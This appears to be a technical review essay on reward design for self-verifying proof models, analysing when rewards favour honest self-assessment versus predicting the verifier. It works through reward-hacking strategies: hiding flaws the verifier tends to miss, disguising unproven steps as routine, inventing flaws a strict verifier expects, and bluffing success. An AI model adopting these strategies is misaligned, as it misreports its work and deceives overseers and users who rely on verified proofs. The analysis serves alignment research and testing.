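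Training can teach a verifier the shortcut of judging a solution by the difficulty of the problem. Shi and Jin (2025) warn of this in *Heimdall*, which describes a verifier they trained at ByteDance to judge another model's solutions. They collected 16 solutions to each problem. If all 16 were wrong, the verifier could earn its reward by identifying the problem as hard, and if all 16 were right, by identifying it as easy. Shi and Jin therefore removed both kinds of problem. Accuracy on AIME 2024 then rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training. A run without the filter did worse, and the gap widened as training went on.

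The filter removes only the extreme cases. For a problem with 15 right solutions out of 16, a verifier that accepts everything is still right 94% of the time. Taking equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem would lower that to 50%, but it would use fewer of the solutions.

In Shi and Jin's main result, Heimdall judged about 96% of AIME 2025 solutions correctly by majority vote over repeated checks. About 54% of the solutions were right, so accepting every one would have scored about 54%. Shi and Jin also tested Heimdall on ten olympiad proofs, although it had trained only on problems with final answers. It judged nine correctly, accepting both valid proofs and rejecting seven of the eight flawed ones. Rejecting every proof would have got eight right, so the result is encouraging, but the test is far too small to settle whether the skill carries over to proofs.

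### Rewarding only the verdict

Chen and colleagues found that learning to solve problems did not reliably make their models better judges. They also tried the reverse, rewarding three models only for judging their own answers. To keep the models from always giving the same verdict, they filled each training batch with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that doing so would be right half the time. They also dropped problems on which every answer was wrong. Because they balanced each batch rather than each problem, a model could still use a problem's difficulty as a clue to whether an answer was right.

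After 1,000 steps, these models solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They were also much briefer, particularly the largest:

| Model size | Solved after solving training | Solved after verdict training | Tokens after solving training | Tokens after verdict training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
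| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues think that the models learned to notice errors while solving and so wrote less useless checking. To support this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions and asked the models to continue. The model trained on verdicts recovered from the mistakes more often than the one trained on solving.

However, this comparison is between two kinds of training, and much of the models' score may not have come from either. The largest model scored 74.7% on the MATH test after verdict training. Liu and colleagues, using somewhat different settings, had measured 73.8% for the same model before any such training.

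The three models judged another model's solutions with 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5% accuracy. The smallest scored nearly 17 points higher than the untrained model, while the largest scored less than a point higher than the version trained on solving. These are again plain accuracies, so interpreting them requires knowing how many of the solutions were right.

Chen and colleagues also combined the two rewards. Alternating phases of solving and judging raised the share of problems solved to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, better than solving training alone at every size. Mixing both rewards in every step, which is closer to DeepSeek's design, gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%. For the largest model, that was worse than solving training alone.

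### Choosing among answers to one problem

Neither shortcut helps when a program uses self-verdicts to weight a vote. The program can sample several answers to the same problem and give more weight to those the model judges correct. A constant verdict, or one based on the problem's difficulty, gives every answer the same weight and so doesn't change the result.

The gains in such votes are small. For Chen and colleagues' smallest model, adding self-verdicts raised the vote's accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench, and made no difference on Minerva. For the copy trained on solving, adding them lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH and 2.2 on Minerva. With four answers per problem, RISE's self-verdicts added 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for the largest.

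The result of a weighted vote can also fail to reflect good judgement. Zhou and colleagues describe a question with four identical wrong answers, each with a weight of 1, and one right answer with a weight of 2. The weights rank the right answer above each wrong one, but the wrong answer still wins the vote by 4 to 2.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write code, which a program checks by running tests, and to score two of its own solutions to the same problem side by side. When the model then had to choose among 16 solutions on one set of coding problems, it chose correctly 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score solutions one at a time. Models that score solutions one at a time tend to give most of them top marks. In one example, a model gave 12 of 16 solutions a score of 10 out of 10, though only four were correct.

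Singh and colleagues first had to stop the model from exploiting the reward. The reward, like DeepSeek's, was lower the further the model's score was from the true one, and the model learned to give every solution a middle score. On average, a middle score gets no more reward than a confident verdict, but it also gets no less when the model can't yet tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers now reward only scores within 0.2 of the true one, so middle scores get nothing.

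Singh and colleagues also warn that the model may start writing empty or obviously broken programs, since these are the easiest to judge. In their design, solutions and verdicts earn separate rewards, so writing a bad program is never directly rewarded, and the problem would have to arise from training one network on both tasks. DeepSeek's reward makes the connection direct, because a proof and its self-verdict share one advantage. Singh and colleagues' remedy is to train on a pair of solutions only if at least one is correct. This removes the reward for recognising two failures, but it also removes the model's practice on problems where all its attempts were wrong.

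## Does the reward favour telling the truth or predicting the verifier?

Checking a model's self-assessment against an answer key rewards the model for being right about its own work. DeepSeek's reward depends instead on a verifier, which can misjudge a proof. When it does, a model gets a higher reward for predicting the verifier's score than for stating what it can tell about the proof. Honesty can still bring a higher reward on average, but only if the verifier catches most of the flaws the model knows of. Several of the language models that researchers have tested as verifiers catch too few of them.

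### Two policies that differ only when the verifier errs

Suppose a model has written a proof, checked it, and knows whether it is correct. A truthful model then states what it can tell about the proof. A model that predicts the grader states the score it expects from the verifier, whatever it can tell. If the meta-verifier accepts both models' self-analyses, the rewards are:

| Proof | Verifier's score | Reward for the truthful verdict | Reward for predicting the verifier |
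| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

When the verifier is right, a model that tells the truth and a model that predicts the verifier write the same verdict and earn the same reward, so training can't favour either. Their rewards differ only when the verifier is wrong, and both kinds of error favour the model that predicts the verifier.

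If the verifier misses a fatal flaw, the truthful verdict is 0 but the verifier's score is 1, so the factor 1 − |s′ − s| is 0 and the self-analysis earns nothing. The meta-verifier may confirm that the reported flaw is real and give the analysis ms = 1, but the product is still 0. DeepSeek's system would then contain a confirmed report of a fatal flaw in a proof that it had just given full marks, and the confirmation would not change the reward.

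Lowering the proof's score after such a report would discourage honesty further, because the admission would then receive 0.24 instead of 0.76. DeepSeek could instead keep the proof's score unchanged and add the full 0.24 bonus whenever the meta-verifier confirms the flaw. The admission would then receive 1.00, the same as the false claim. Shao and colleagues don't describe such a rule.

The verifier can also reject a correct proof. A truthful self-score of 1 then earns nothing, while a model that predicts the rejection can score itself 0, make up a flaw, and earn up to 0.24. Meta-verification is meant to prevent this, since an analysis whose flaws are all made up should get ms = 0. But the same network is both verifier and meta-verifier, so if it wrongly raises an objection when verifying, it may also accept that objection when meta-verifying. The generator can then earn the reward just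 by guessing the objection.

The meta-verifier's rubric also has a loophole. An analysis that names no defects gets 0.5 if its score doesn't match the analysis, so a model can score its own proof 0, name no flaw, and still receive a reward of 0.12 when the verifier rejects the proof.

Shao and colleagues also don't have the meta-verifier lower ms for omitted issues, so the rubric doesn't prevent a model from hiding flaws. A model that has detected both a fatal gap and a small algebra slip in its proof can report only the slip and give itself 0.5. If the verifier also found only the slip, the model receives the full bonus.

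### When admitting a known flaw still pays

A model doesn't know in advance whether the verifier will catch a particular flaw. Suppose it knows that its proof has a fatal flaw, and that the verifier catches flaws like this with probability d. If the verifier catches the flaw, s is 0, and otherwise s is 1. Let m be the average ms for an admission, and let a clean claim of success get ms = 1. The expected values of R_Z are

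- admitting the flaw: m · d
- claiming success: 1 − d

Admitting the flaw therefore pays more when

d > 1 / (1 + m)

If admissions get ms = 0.8 on average, the verifier has to catch more than about 56% of such flaws for admitting them to earn more reward than claiming success. This matches the 44% threshold for claiming success that applied to an unsure model. A model that is certain its proof is broken but gives it a 45% chance of passing has the same incentive as a model that honestly believes its proof has a 45% chance of being right, so both do best by claiming success.

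Minor gaps need a better verifier. The verifier gives 0.5 if it catches the gap and 1 if it doesn't, and an admission means a self-verdict of 0.5. The condition becomes d > (2 − m) / (1 + m):

| Average ms for admissions | Fatal flaw: admitting pays if the verifier catches more than | Minor gap: admitting pays if the verifier catches more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 58% |
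| 0.8 | 56% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | never |

A high average catch rate isn't enough if the model can tell which flaws the verifier tends to miss. Suppose that 80% of a model's fatal flaws are of a kind that the verifier catches 95% of the time, and 20% are of a kind that it catches only 20% of the time. The verifier catches 80% overall, well above the threshold. With m = 0.8, the average R_Z for three strategies is:

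| Strategy | Average R_Z |
| --- | --- |
| Claim success every time | 0.20 |
| Admit every flaw | 0.64 |
| Admit the flaws the verifier usually catches and hide the others | 0.77 |

The selective model would look honest in most statistics because it reports four fifths of the flaws in its proofs. It omits the flaws that people relying on the verifier are least likely to discover.

GRPO could reinforce this strongly. Suppose eight responses contain the same fatal flaw, the verifier misses it every time, and only one response admits it. That response gets a reward of 0.76 and the others get 1.00. If GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation, the lone admission gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas it would get +2.65 if the verifier caught the flaw every time.

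### The proof itself can hide the gap

The model also chooses how to write the proof, and here the incentives are stronger. Suppose it can't close a gap. If it writes in the proof that a step remains unproven, the verifier should give 0, and an honest self-verdict then earns at most 0.24. It could instead present the step as routine, as many AI solutions to the First Proof problems did. If the verifier accepts this and the model claims success, it earns 1.00, of which 0.76 is for the proof.

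Even a model that always admits its flaws in the self-analysis has a reason to disguise them in the proof. The verifier doesn't read the self-analysis, so the admission costs nothing there. If the verifier catches the disguised gap with probability d, the model's expected reward is

0.24 · m · d + 0.76 · (1 − d)

compared with 0.24 · m for stating the gap openly in the proof. The disguise earns more by (0.76 − 0.24m)(1 − d), which is positive unless the verifier catches every such gap. With m = 0.8 and a verifier that catches 90%, the model earns 0.25 by disguising the gap and 0.19 by stating it. DeepSeek's reward can therefore favour an honest self-analysis attached to a misleading proof.

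Shao and colleagues intended the model to repair a known gap rather than disguise it. A repaired proof earns 1.00 whenever the verifier judges it correctly, while a proof with a disguised gap earns 1.00 only when the verifier misses the gap. If the verifier catches 90% of disguised gaps, claiming success on such a proof earns only 0.10 on average. A good verifier thus gives the model a strong incentive to do better mathematics, which is probably the best argument for the design.

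But a model can try to repair the gap first and disguise it only if that fails. If the repair works with probability r, this earns

r + (1 − r)(1 − d)

on average, which is never less than disguising the gap at once. The verifier's quality therefore matters most for gaps that the model can't repair, and these are common on hard problems. For such a gap, stating it in both the proof and the self-analysis earns 0.192 with m = 0.8, while hiding it in both earns 1 − d. Complete openness beats complete concealment only if the verifier catches more than 81% of the disguised gaps.

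In GRPO, one response that successfully hides a gap can also outweigh several honest failures. If it passes while the other seven responses state their gaps openly, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of +2.65.

### The argument from *Eliciting latent knowledge*

These calculations are a special case of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a part of it called the reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

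Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it goes on showing the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. The argument that training might produce the human simulator has five steps:

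1. The AI knows things that its judge can't see.
2. Its reward in training depends on the judge's opinion.
3. It is able to predict that opinion.
4. When the judge is right, both reporters give the same answer and earn the same reward. When the judge is wrong, the simulator earns more, because it copies the mistake.
5. Rewards therefore never favour the direct translator. Training may still find it, if it is the easier of the two to learn, but it may find the simulator instead.

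Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make the direct translator easier to learn. For example, developers could penalise complexity, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the AI represents the world very differently from people, translating its knowledge could be more complex than simulating a person. The researchers reject a training method as soon as they can describe a case in which it fails, however unlikely, so their argument shows that a simulator could emerge but not how probable that is. They find it plausible at first sight that the simplest method would produce an honest reporter.

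How well do the five steps describe a proof generator? The reward clearly depends on the judge, since it includes the verifier's score and no score from an expert. The generator is also unusually well placed to predict the verifier's score, because it starts as a copy of the verifier and has the grading rubric in its prompt. Shao and colleagues write that they make it "explicitly aware of its reward function".

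The verifier also errs far more often than the argument requires. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter took 10,000 examples to train, training could safely tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. Language models judging hard proofs err thousands of times more often. However, the model benefits only from errors it can predict, which are also the concern of an Alignment Forum post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. As one remedy, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when the judge is confident that it is wrong. DeepSeek could approximate this by scoring self-verdicts only on proofs where many separate analyses agree, although the analyses may all miss the same flaw.

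When the argument is applied to proofs, its weakest step is the claim that the AI knows more than its judge. In the vault example, the AI correctly predicts what the camera will show after the theft, so it must have worked out that the thief tampered with the camera. A flawed proof doesn't show that the model knows about the flaw. The verifier reads the same proof as the generator and starts with the same skill, so the two will often overlook the same gap. In those cases, a truthful model and one that predicts the grader would both give the proof a score of 1.

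But the generator has information the verifier lacks. The verifier sees only the problem and the finished proof, so it doesn't know if the generator tried several times to prove a lemma, failed, and asserted it anyway. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar advantage for a person who tampers with the camera on purpose. If the camera's software has a hundred possible weaknesses, that person knows which one to check, while an observer may check three others and find nothing.

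It is unclear whether a proof generator can more easily learn to evaluate its proofs honestly or to predict the verifier's judgement. DeepSeek's prompt asks for a faithful evaluation, which may initially favour honesty. Predicting the verifier may also need little extra learning, since the generator starts with the verifier's weights.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They show that if training responds only to an agent's behaviour, it can't guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that simulates the evaluation could behave exactly like an honest one throughout training and differ only afterwards.

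The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't directly cover a generator that is better at mathematics than its verifier, because Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its information and explicitly set aside differences in mathematical skill.

### How often do proof verifiers err?

Shao and colleagues don't report how often their verifier misses flaws, but there are figures for other models. *AdvancedMathBench* compares eleven model configurations as verifiers of the same 888 expert-labelled proofs. Six of them are:

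| Verifier | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 55.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% |

Six of the eleven rejected more than 56% of the flawed proofs, so with m = 0.8 they would make admitting a fatal flaw worthwhile. None reached the 81% at which complete openness beats complete concealment. The benchmark's own trained verifier reached 85% on a smaller set of proofs, but it needed eight passes.

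These rates are rough guides to d. The verifiers would probably catch more flaws in ordinary proofs than in this hard set, but a gap a model has deliberately disguised may be harder to catch than an accidental one.

The verifiers that catch the most flaws also tend to reject more correct proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about details that mathematicians conventionally leave out. A proof-writing model could learn to predict this kind of error and report an "omitted detail" in a proof that it would otherwise correctly judge complete. An equally strict meta-verifier might well accept that report.

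Smaller verifiers can be close to the threshold. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whole proofs and tested them on 238 human-labelled proofs, 97 of them flawed. Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of the proofs correctly, compared with 59% for accepting every proof.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter model rejected 62% of proofs with unjustified assumptions, 57% of those with incomplete logic and 56% of those with made-up conclusions. Overall, it caught about 57% of the flawed proofs, up from about 44% before training and just above the 56% threshold. Verifiers also tend to accept too many proofs early in their training, so a developer who used an unfinished one would reward false claims more often.

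All these figures come from fixed sets of proofs. During reinforcement learning, the generator's proofs change in response to the verifier and may drift towards the flaws it misses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors in training, describes one study in which random errors of up to 15%, applied to whole groups of answers, did only limited harm. In another study, however, the model began producing answers that a yes-or-no judge wrongly accepted, and training on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs. Of the wrongly accepted answers, 88% were empty.

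A better verifier reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and science questions with two verifiers and checking the results with a panel of stronger judges. The weaker verifier agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. With the weaker verifier, rewards rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With the stronger one, the gap was smaller, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the improvements the verifier newly credited.

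DeepSeek retrained the verifier in every round, which partly guards against this drift. But once the verifier and meta-verifier supplied the labels themselves, a flaw that they consistently missed would have stayed hidden.

### Using Lean as an independent standard

A reward that compared self-verdicts with something other than a language model's opinion would remove much of the incentive to predict the verifier. The proof assistant Lean could provide this, even for proofs in prose. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, label the individual steps of natural-language proofs as follows:

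1. A model writes a proof as numbered steps in prose and pairs each one with a formal step in Lean. It doesn't see Lean's response.
2. Lean checks the formal steps in order. The prose steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect.
3. A second model decides whether the failure comes from the mathematics or only from the Lean code. It may repair the code once. If the formal proof compiles, it checks that the prose states the same mathematics.

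They labelled 10,634 proofs in this way without human annotation and used them to train verifiers. A developer could apply the same idea to self-verdicts. The generator would write the paired steps along with its proof, and the reward would depend on how well its self-verdict matched Lean's result. Whenever Lean and the verifier disagreed, the generator would lose reward by predicting the verifier.

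A second language model would probably be a less independent standard than Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four commercial models label 200 held-out proofs, and all four got the same 26 wrong. This suggests that the models' errors are correlated, although some of the labels used to score them may be wrong.

Lean's acceptances are much more reliable than its rejections. In an early check, Claude Opus 5 reviewed proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the failures that seemed to come from the Lean code, but in each of the two largest groups of mathematical errors they kept, Claude had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound.

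A reward based on these labels would therefore sometimes punish a model for truthfully calling a sound proof correct. The model could then learn to predict when its Lean code will fail, which is a new way of predicting the grader. Developers could limit this by having experts review the rejected proofs. They could also use only the labels from proofs that Lean accepts, but those would teach the model nothing about admitting flaws.

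A true verdict also doesn't guarantee an honest explanation. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models so that a small added component could decode a checker's verdict from the model's internal representation of an explanation. In an experiment with code, the decoded verdict matched the checker's 98.6% of the time, yet the written explanations described unrelated algorithms. A proof generator could give itself the right score and support it with an analysis that has little to do with how it reached that score.

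### A test that would separate the two policies

Because the two policies differ only where the verifier errs, a useful test has to focus on its mistakes:

1. Researchers collect the generator's own proofs that the verifier passed.
2. Experts identify those with a fatal flaw, with Lean's help where possible.
3. A fresh copy of the generator reviews the flawed proofs, with no mention of a reward or a verifier. The researchers keep only the flaws that it finds reliably.
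4. They look up the self-verdicts that the generator gave these proofs in its original responses.

A truthful model should usually have given these proofs 0, while a model that predicts the grader should have given them 1. Without the third step, a 1 might only mean that the model couldn't find the flaw. The third step doesn't fully remove this doubt, because a model may overlook a flaw while writing and find it on a second reading.

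Matched pairs of proofs would help show whether the generator is telling the truth or predicting the verifier. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on proposals for solving the vault problem, discusses situations that look identical to the judge but differ in reality. A simulator gives the same answer in both situations, while a direct translator doesn't. Researchers could pair each flawed proof that the verifier passes with a repaired version that it also passes, and ask the generator to judge both. A truthful model should score the flawed version lower. Researchers would need to check which version scores lower, because a model that varies its answers at random could also give the two different scores.

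A different approach is to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a method for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task above all, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

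They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that had no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned the grader rewards, and this dependence had grown during training.

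The same method would suit a proof generator. One copy would learn from the documents that the verifier never notices a lemma falsely credited to the literature, and the other that it always does. Both would then judge the same flawed proofs. The documents don't change the proofs, so a truthful model's verdicts should barely change, while those of a model that predicts the verifier should shift with its new belief. Telling the model in the prompt what the verifier notices would be less reliable. Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognise such a statement as a test and give the answer they think the testers want.

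The test should use only fatal flaws. Whether a small omission deserves 0.5 or 1 depends partly on the grader's standards, so even a truthful model might change its verdict after learning that the verifier is lenient about small omissions. Researchers should also compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model. For the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced broken promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

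To find out whether the self-analysis reward causes the behaviour, researchers would also have to test a generator trained without that reward. Nobody appears to have done this with a proof-writing model. The closest evidence comes from simpler tasks, such as those in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), where the model gets the reward for making a claim, whether or not the claim is true, and doesn't have to prove it.

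## When does a model learn to claim success although it can tell otherwise?

A model can learn to claim success against its own judgment when an unchecked claim earns more reward, on average, than an honest verdict that needs evidence. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov) derives the threshold at which this happens and tests it on small models, using tasks simple enough for a program to determine the truth.

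In one task, a model reads a short Python function with its specification and must decide whether the function is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it must also give a counterexample, an input that makes the function fail, which a program can check. Tests can't confirm the answer CORRECT, because a function that passes every test may still fail on some other input. For example, one function should compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression but uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9. Before reinforcement learning, one model's most likely answer was that this function is correct, but three of its eight sampled answers gave a valid counterexample.

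A model receives a reward of b for answering CORRECT, whether or not the function is correct. It receives r for answering BUGGY, but only if it gives a valid counterexample. Bottman and Oblomkov call it a bluff when a model declares a buggy function correct. A bluff always gets b, while an honest attempt may get nothing. A proof generator has a similar choice. It can give its own proof a 1 without any evidence, but it has to name a real flaw to get full credit for admitting that the proof is flawed.

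### The threshold for honesty

Let p be the share of honest attempts whose evidence passes the check, so that an attempt earns pr on average. Suppose GRPO samples n answers about the same buggy function, of which k are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The group's expected average reward is

(k · b + (n − k) · pr) / n

Bottman and Oblomkov subtract this average from each reward and don't divide by the standard deviation. The expected advantages are then

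- bluff: (b − pr) · (n − k) / n
- attempt: (pr − b) · k / n

The mix of answers changes the size of these advantages but not their sign. Any group with both kinds of answer favours honesty if pr/b is above 1 and bluffing if it is below 1.

Their main model started with p = 0.77, and they set b to 0.6. In a group of eight answers with two bluffs, three values of r give these results:

| r | pr | pr/b | Advantage of a bluff | Advantage of an attempt |
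| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.621 | 0.478 | 0.80 | +0.091 | −0.030 |
| 0.779 | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.831 | 0.640 | 1.07 | −0.030 | +0.010 |

In the first row, a successful honest answer earns slightly more reward than a bluff, but training still favours bluffing because 23% of honest attempts fail and earn nothing. To break even, a successful honest answer has to earn 1/0.77, or about 1.3, times as much as a bluff. That ratio would rise to 2 for a model that found valid evidence only half the time.

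This comparison uses a much older rule for deciding when to decline to answer, known as Chow's rule after C. Chow's 1970 paper on recognition systems. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule's general form, in which a system declines whenever the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from declining. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2. The system then picks one of two classes only if that class's probability is above 80%, and it makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%. The threshold λ / (1 + λ) for claiming success follows from the same rule with c = 1 / (1 + λ).

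In Chow's setting, a model with doubts should decline, because declining earns a guaranteed score. The reward for judging code guarantees a score for bluffing instead, so a model that doubts it can find a counterexample should overclaim. Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, so *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) calibrates a system's confidence before applying the rule. Bottman and Oblomkov can avoid this problem because their checker measures p directly.

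### Seven tests of the threshold

Most of the experiments used Datalog, a simple language for logical rules. Suppose A and B are facts, and the rules are "A and B give C" and "C gives D". D is then derivable, and the model can prove it by listing the steps. If the second rule is "F gives D" instead, D is not derivable, and the model can prove this by listing everything that follows (A, B and C). The problems in the experiments had 20 symbols, with proofs two or three levels deep. The reward was 1 for DERIVABLE with a valid proof, 0.6 for DERIVABLE without one, r for UNDERIVABLE with a valid list, and 0 for UNDERIVABLE with an invalid list.

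Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded unproved claims in Datalog, although a developer would have no reason to, since a program can check both kinds of evidence. They did this to imitate the code task, where a claim of CORRECT can't be checked, while still knowing exactly which claims were true. When they rewarded only valid evidence, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

The third task was grade-school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three rewards leaves every advantage unchanged and gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ. As in Chow's rule, "I don't know" is the option with a guaranteed reward, and the danger is that the model will choose it for problems it can solve.

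For each model, they looked for the ratio below which honesty collapses. They measured honesty as the share of underivable problems or buggy functions on which the model gave the honest verdict. For mathematics, they used the share of problems it answered. A run collapsed if this share ended at 20% or less and survived if it ended at 60% or more. Two of the Datalog models had first gone through "sharpening", a training phase that rewarded only valid evidence and so raised p.

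| Task | Model | p before training | Highest pr/b at which all runs collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which all runs survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datalog, two levels | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels | Same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels | Same, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
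| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, which is good evidence for a simple formula with no fitted constants. But most of the limits in the table rest on one run, and the gaps for code are wide. Two models also did not collapse below 1, which contradicts the formula if p stays fixed.

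In the mathematics runs, the break-even penalty was λ = 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.34. At four times that penalty, the model collapsed to answering "I don't know" on at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

### Why some models recover

The checker rewards only valid evidence, so the model gets better at producing it and p rises during training. While p is below the threshold, bluffs gradually replace honest attempts, but the remaining attempts succeed more and more often. Honesty recovers if p rises far enough before the attempts disappear.

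To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control with random rewards. An honest verdict received r with a fixed probability equal to the model's initial p, whether or not the evidence was valid. Honest verdicts therefore had the same average reward at the start, but the model gained nothing by improving its evidence.

At pr/b = 0.95, all four Datalog runs with the real checker became much less honest, one falling to 6%, and then recovered to end 68–85% honest. Their p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, raising pr/b to about 1.06. All four runs with random rewards collapsed. Across the nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while all nine with random rewards collapsed.

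Little of the rise in p came from the models choosing easier problems for their honest attempts. At the end of the checked runs at 0.95, the honest attempts succeeded 12 percentage points more often than the original model's attempts, and easier problems accounted for about 1 of those points.

Near the threshold, the outcome depends partly on luck. At 0.93, one of two runs survived, although both had looked alike for the first 30 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation of the race and used it to predict the three-level Datalog runs at 0.92 before those runs finished. The simulation gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three recovered, though from step 60 all were more honest than any run with random rewards.

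### Why collapse is hard to reverse

If every answer in a group is a bluff, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Honest answers could earn more than bluffs at that point, but training can't reinforce answers that the model no longer produces.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. As the probability of one kind of outcome approaches 1, the update shrinks in proportion to the probability of all other outcomes. They trained a small network to solve mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.4 for going to an easily reached safe square. Under GRPO, the network soon went to the safe square every time. Under another common method, a safe-square reward of 0.1 made the network stop using that square, 0.2 preserved some success at reaching the goal, and 0.3 or more led to collapse.

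Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from the original. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports that when a model collapses into refusing every question, the penalty's pull back toward the original can fade along with the reward signal.

Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by maximising a different quantity:

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log P(no error)

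Here c sets how much the model should avoid errors. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training still pushes strongly towards success even when success has become rare. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points compared with ordinary training. But this method needs a checker that recognises errors. If a proof verifier passed a flawed proof, the method would count it as a success and reinforce it.

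### The early pull towards bluffing

Even above the threshold, some models first become less honest. This happens because CORRECT is the right answer for correct functions and the bluff for buggy ones. Each time training reinforces CORRECT on a correct function, the change carries over to buggy functions too. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, one step of training makes the model more honest only if

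p̃r / b > 1 + κ

The tilde on p means that functions count more if the model is still undecided about them. The extra term, κ, measures the pull from the correct functions:

κ = s · (W_o · c) / (W_t · b)

- W_t is the amount of indecision on buggy functions. If the model calls a function buggy with probability h, that function adds h(1 − h), which is largest at 50% and zero when the verdict never varies.
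- W_o is the same sum for correct functions.
- c is how much less the wrong verdict earns than the right one on correct functions. It is unrelated to the c in the formula of Arora and colleagues.
- s is how far an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy function. If s is 1, the model's verdicts on both kinds of function move together.

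On code, c equals b, the two amounts of indecision were about equal, and s was 0.89 for one model and 0.99 for the other, so κ was close to 1. An honest verdict therefore had to bring about twice as much reward as a bluff for honesty to rise from the first step. In terms of the original p, the required pr/b was about 2.1.

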